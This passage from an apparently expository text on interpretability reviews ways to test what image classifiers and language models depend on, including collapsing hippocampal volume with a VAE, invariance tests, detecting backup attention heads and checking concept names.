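Jin, Dwyer and Fletcher (2024), in *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions*, ran such a test on classifiers that tell Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. The input was brain scans of 925 people, cropped to the hippocampus, a structure that shrinks in the disease. Doctors already know that its volume is informative, but that doesn't mean that a network has learned to use it. Jin and colleagues therefore gave every scan the same hippocampal volume:

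1. Encode the scan with a VAE trained on such scans.
2. Decode the latent variables and measure the volume in the resulting picture.
3. Move the latent variables a small step in the direction that brings the volume closer to the dataset's average most quickly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the volume reaches the average, then give the decoded picture to the classifier.

The procedure needs gradients of the volume measurement and the decoder, but only outputs from the classifier. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for patients and healthy people, so guessing scores 0.5.

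| Property held constant | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, original scans | 0.821 |
| None, scans redrawn by the VAE | 0.816 |
| Volume | 0.530 |
| Aspect ratio | 0.798 |
| Average brightness | 0.806 |
| Random linear features | 0.816 |

Fixing the volume left the classifier almost unable to recognise the disease, while fixing a random feature made no difference. The edits were precise, leaving less than 2% of the original spread in volume.

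The classifier may have lost more than information about volume. The VAE keeps the pictures realistic, so properties that usually vary with volume, such as details of shape, can change along with it. When Jin and colleagues changed the pixels directly, accuracy fell only to 0.772 and varied more between runs. They suggest that these pictures were unrealistic and made the classifier unpredictable. The accuracy of 0.530 is therefore good evidence that the classifier depends on volume or on something closely tied to it.

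Small drops are harder to interpret. In a test with artificial ellipses, the two classes differed only in aspect ratio, and fixing that ratio lowered accuracy from 0.872 to 0.494, as expected. But fixing the vertical position, which is unrelated to class, also lowered accuracy to 0.750, which is 3.6 percentage points below the result of fixing a random feature. For a classifier of six types of cell nucleus, Jin and colleagues conclude that the model uses hue because fixing it gave an accuracy of 0.482, 4.2 points below the random baseline. That gap is barely larger than the one for the irrelevant property of the ellipses. The result for nucleus size, 7.5 points below the baseline, is more convincing.

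Comparing a classifier's answers before and after removal is a better test than comparing its accuracy. A classifier may respond to a cue unrelated to the true label, and removing that cue would then change many answers without lowering accuracy.

### Varying only the discarded variables

An invariance test instead keeps an image's retained variables and replaces its discarded variables with those of another image. The tester decodes the result and runs the original model on it. The model's output should match its output for the unedited reconstruction. If the output changes, the model responds to something that the reduced set leaves out.

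Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez ran such a test on handwritten digits with random nuisance variables. Their classifier received only the retained variables from the start, so the test checked whether their encoder and decoder kept the retained and nuisance variables separate. Testing an existing classifier would mean giving it the decoded images instead.

They also measured how much the pictures changed. An invariance score means little without evidence that the edits were visible, because a decoder that ignored the discarded variables would redraw the same picture every time and get a perfect score.

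If only volume were retained in the hippocampus study, aspect ratio and brightness would be among the discarded properties. Fixing either one lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 points compared with fixing a random feature. But Jin and colleagues fixed one property at a time, and a full test has to vary all the discarded variables together because one can compensate for another.

### Backup variables inside the network

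The same kind of compensation can make a variable that the model uses look unnecessary in a removal test. For example, when the background s is set to zero in the head that computes b + 2s, the bird b alone determines the answer, and only 5% of the answers change. The test misses most of the background's influence because the bird compensates for its removal.

A reduced model can't show which backup mechanisms the original has. More generally, a simpler model may lack some of the original's mechanisms and contain others that the original doesn't have, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the proxy fidelity problem. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found a backup in a small network, where two units represented the same features. Removing both did more damage than the two separate removals added together.

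Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) report in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* that many CLIP neurons encode the same concept. When they replaced the activations of all the neurons in one layer with their averages and ran the later layers as usual, ImageNet accuracy was 52.3%. They then calculated what those neurons contributed to the output through later attention heads, which move information between image patches. When they replaced only that contribution with its average, without letting the later layers respond, accuracy was 29.6%. The first procedure blocked more routes to the output but lowered accuracy less, which they attribute to later layers compensating for the loss.

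Removing one part can also leave an answer unchanged because the evidence is spread over many parts, even when no other part compensates for the loss. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that take images and text, using pictures that conflict with what the models have learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 attention heads changed some answers, and in 85.5% of those cases, removing one head at a time never changed the answer. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for most of the group's effect. Removing single heads still shifted the scores, so measuring scores instead of answers would reveal these partial contributions.

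A dormant backup is harder to find, because removing it from the intact network may have almost no effect even on the scores. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests for backups in the language model GPT-2 small by removing the three attention heads that mainly carry out a task, then measuring how much this increases the effect of removing each other head. Ranking heads by this increase separated the eight already known backups from the rest with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 when heads were ranked by the effect of removing each one from the intact network, and 0.5 for guessing.

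The same two steps should work in an image classifier. The tester holds the retained variables constant, then removes the discarded variables one at a time. Any variable whose removal now matters much more than it did when the retained variables could vary may be a backup. If the behaviour persists when only the retained set is removed, but disappears when the possible backups are removed too, the retained set is at most part of what the model computes with.

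*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent self-repair in language models comes from components that already oppose each other in the intact network. Removing one reduces the opposition to the other, which can look like a response to damage. The paper also shows that replacing a value with zero or with the average can change the network by very different amounts, sometimes taking it outside its normal range. A removal result is more reliable if it holds for several replacement values.

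With enough variables, a classifier can stay accurate after losing the most important ones, even if all of them are meaningless. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) trained a linear model on random "concepts" and removed the 10% that contributed most. The model still classified about 90% of flower photographs and about 20% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. Comparing a removal curve with one for random variables shows how much of its shape comes from information being spread across many variables.

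### Checking the names

A reduced set can pass all the earlier tests even if its variables are misnamed. To check a variable's name, the tester writes it down before collecting new images with and without the named property, then records how strongly the variable responds to each. Some of the images should activate the variable moderately, because a name based only on the strongest examples may not fit the rest. The name is wrong if the variable often responds to images without the property or often fails to respond to images with it.

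Li tested names for the variables on photographs in which people had outlined everyday objects. Li named a variable after an object if at least half of the variable's activation fell inside outlines of that object. On the first 500 images, only 3, 18 and 65 of the 640 variables in the three settings met this standard. On 500 further images, 22 of these 86 names, about a quarter, no longer met it. For a typical variable, the best-matching object covered only 8% to 10% of the activation. Many of the unnamed variables may represent textures or object parts, which had no outlines, so the low numbers don't show that these variables are meaningless.

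Names given by hand are often approximate. The variable that Sharma associates with flap track fairings also responds to parts of the fuselage, and one for the Boeing 737's landing gear also responds to the engines. An auditor who concluded from such names that the classifier ignores engines could be wrong, even if the reduced model reproduced every output.

A variable can also respond correctly to its property and still leak. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". The paper's test starts with the concepts whose true values are least related to the class and adds the others in order. At each stage, it compares how well the model's scores and the true values predict the class. The scores leak if they predict it better than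 the true values do. The test requires true labels for the concepts but no access to the rest of the network.

The weights on named variables can also reveal a problem. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) describes how a concept bottleneck model may use "body paint" and "doors" to recognise cats. Either the scores for these variables respond to something else, or the model has learned an accidental pattern in the training images. New images can help distinguish between these explanations.

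A more demanding test uses the names to predict mistakes. Gandelsman and colleagues wrote descriptions of CLIP's neurons and found that a single neuron often corresponded to unrelated things, such as ships and cars. They used these overlaps to predict which additions to a picture would make CLIP choose the wrong class, then generated pictures containing them. The pictures often misled CLIP, which is better evidence for the descriptions than a good fit to the images they were based on.
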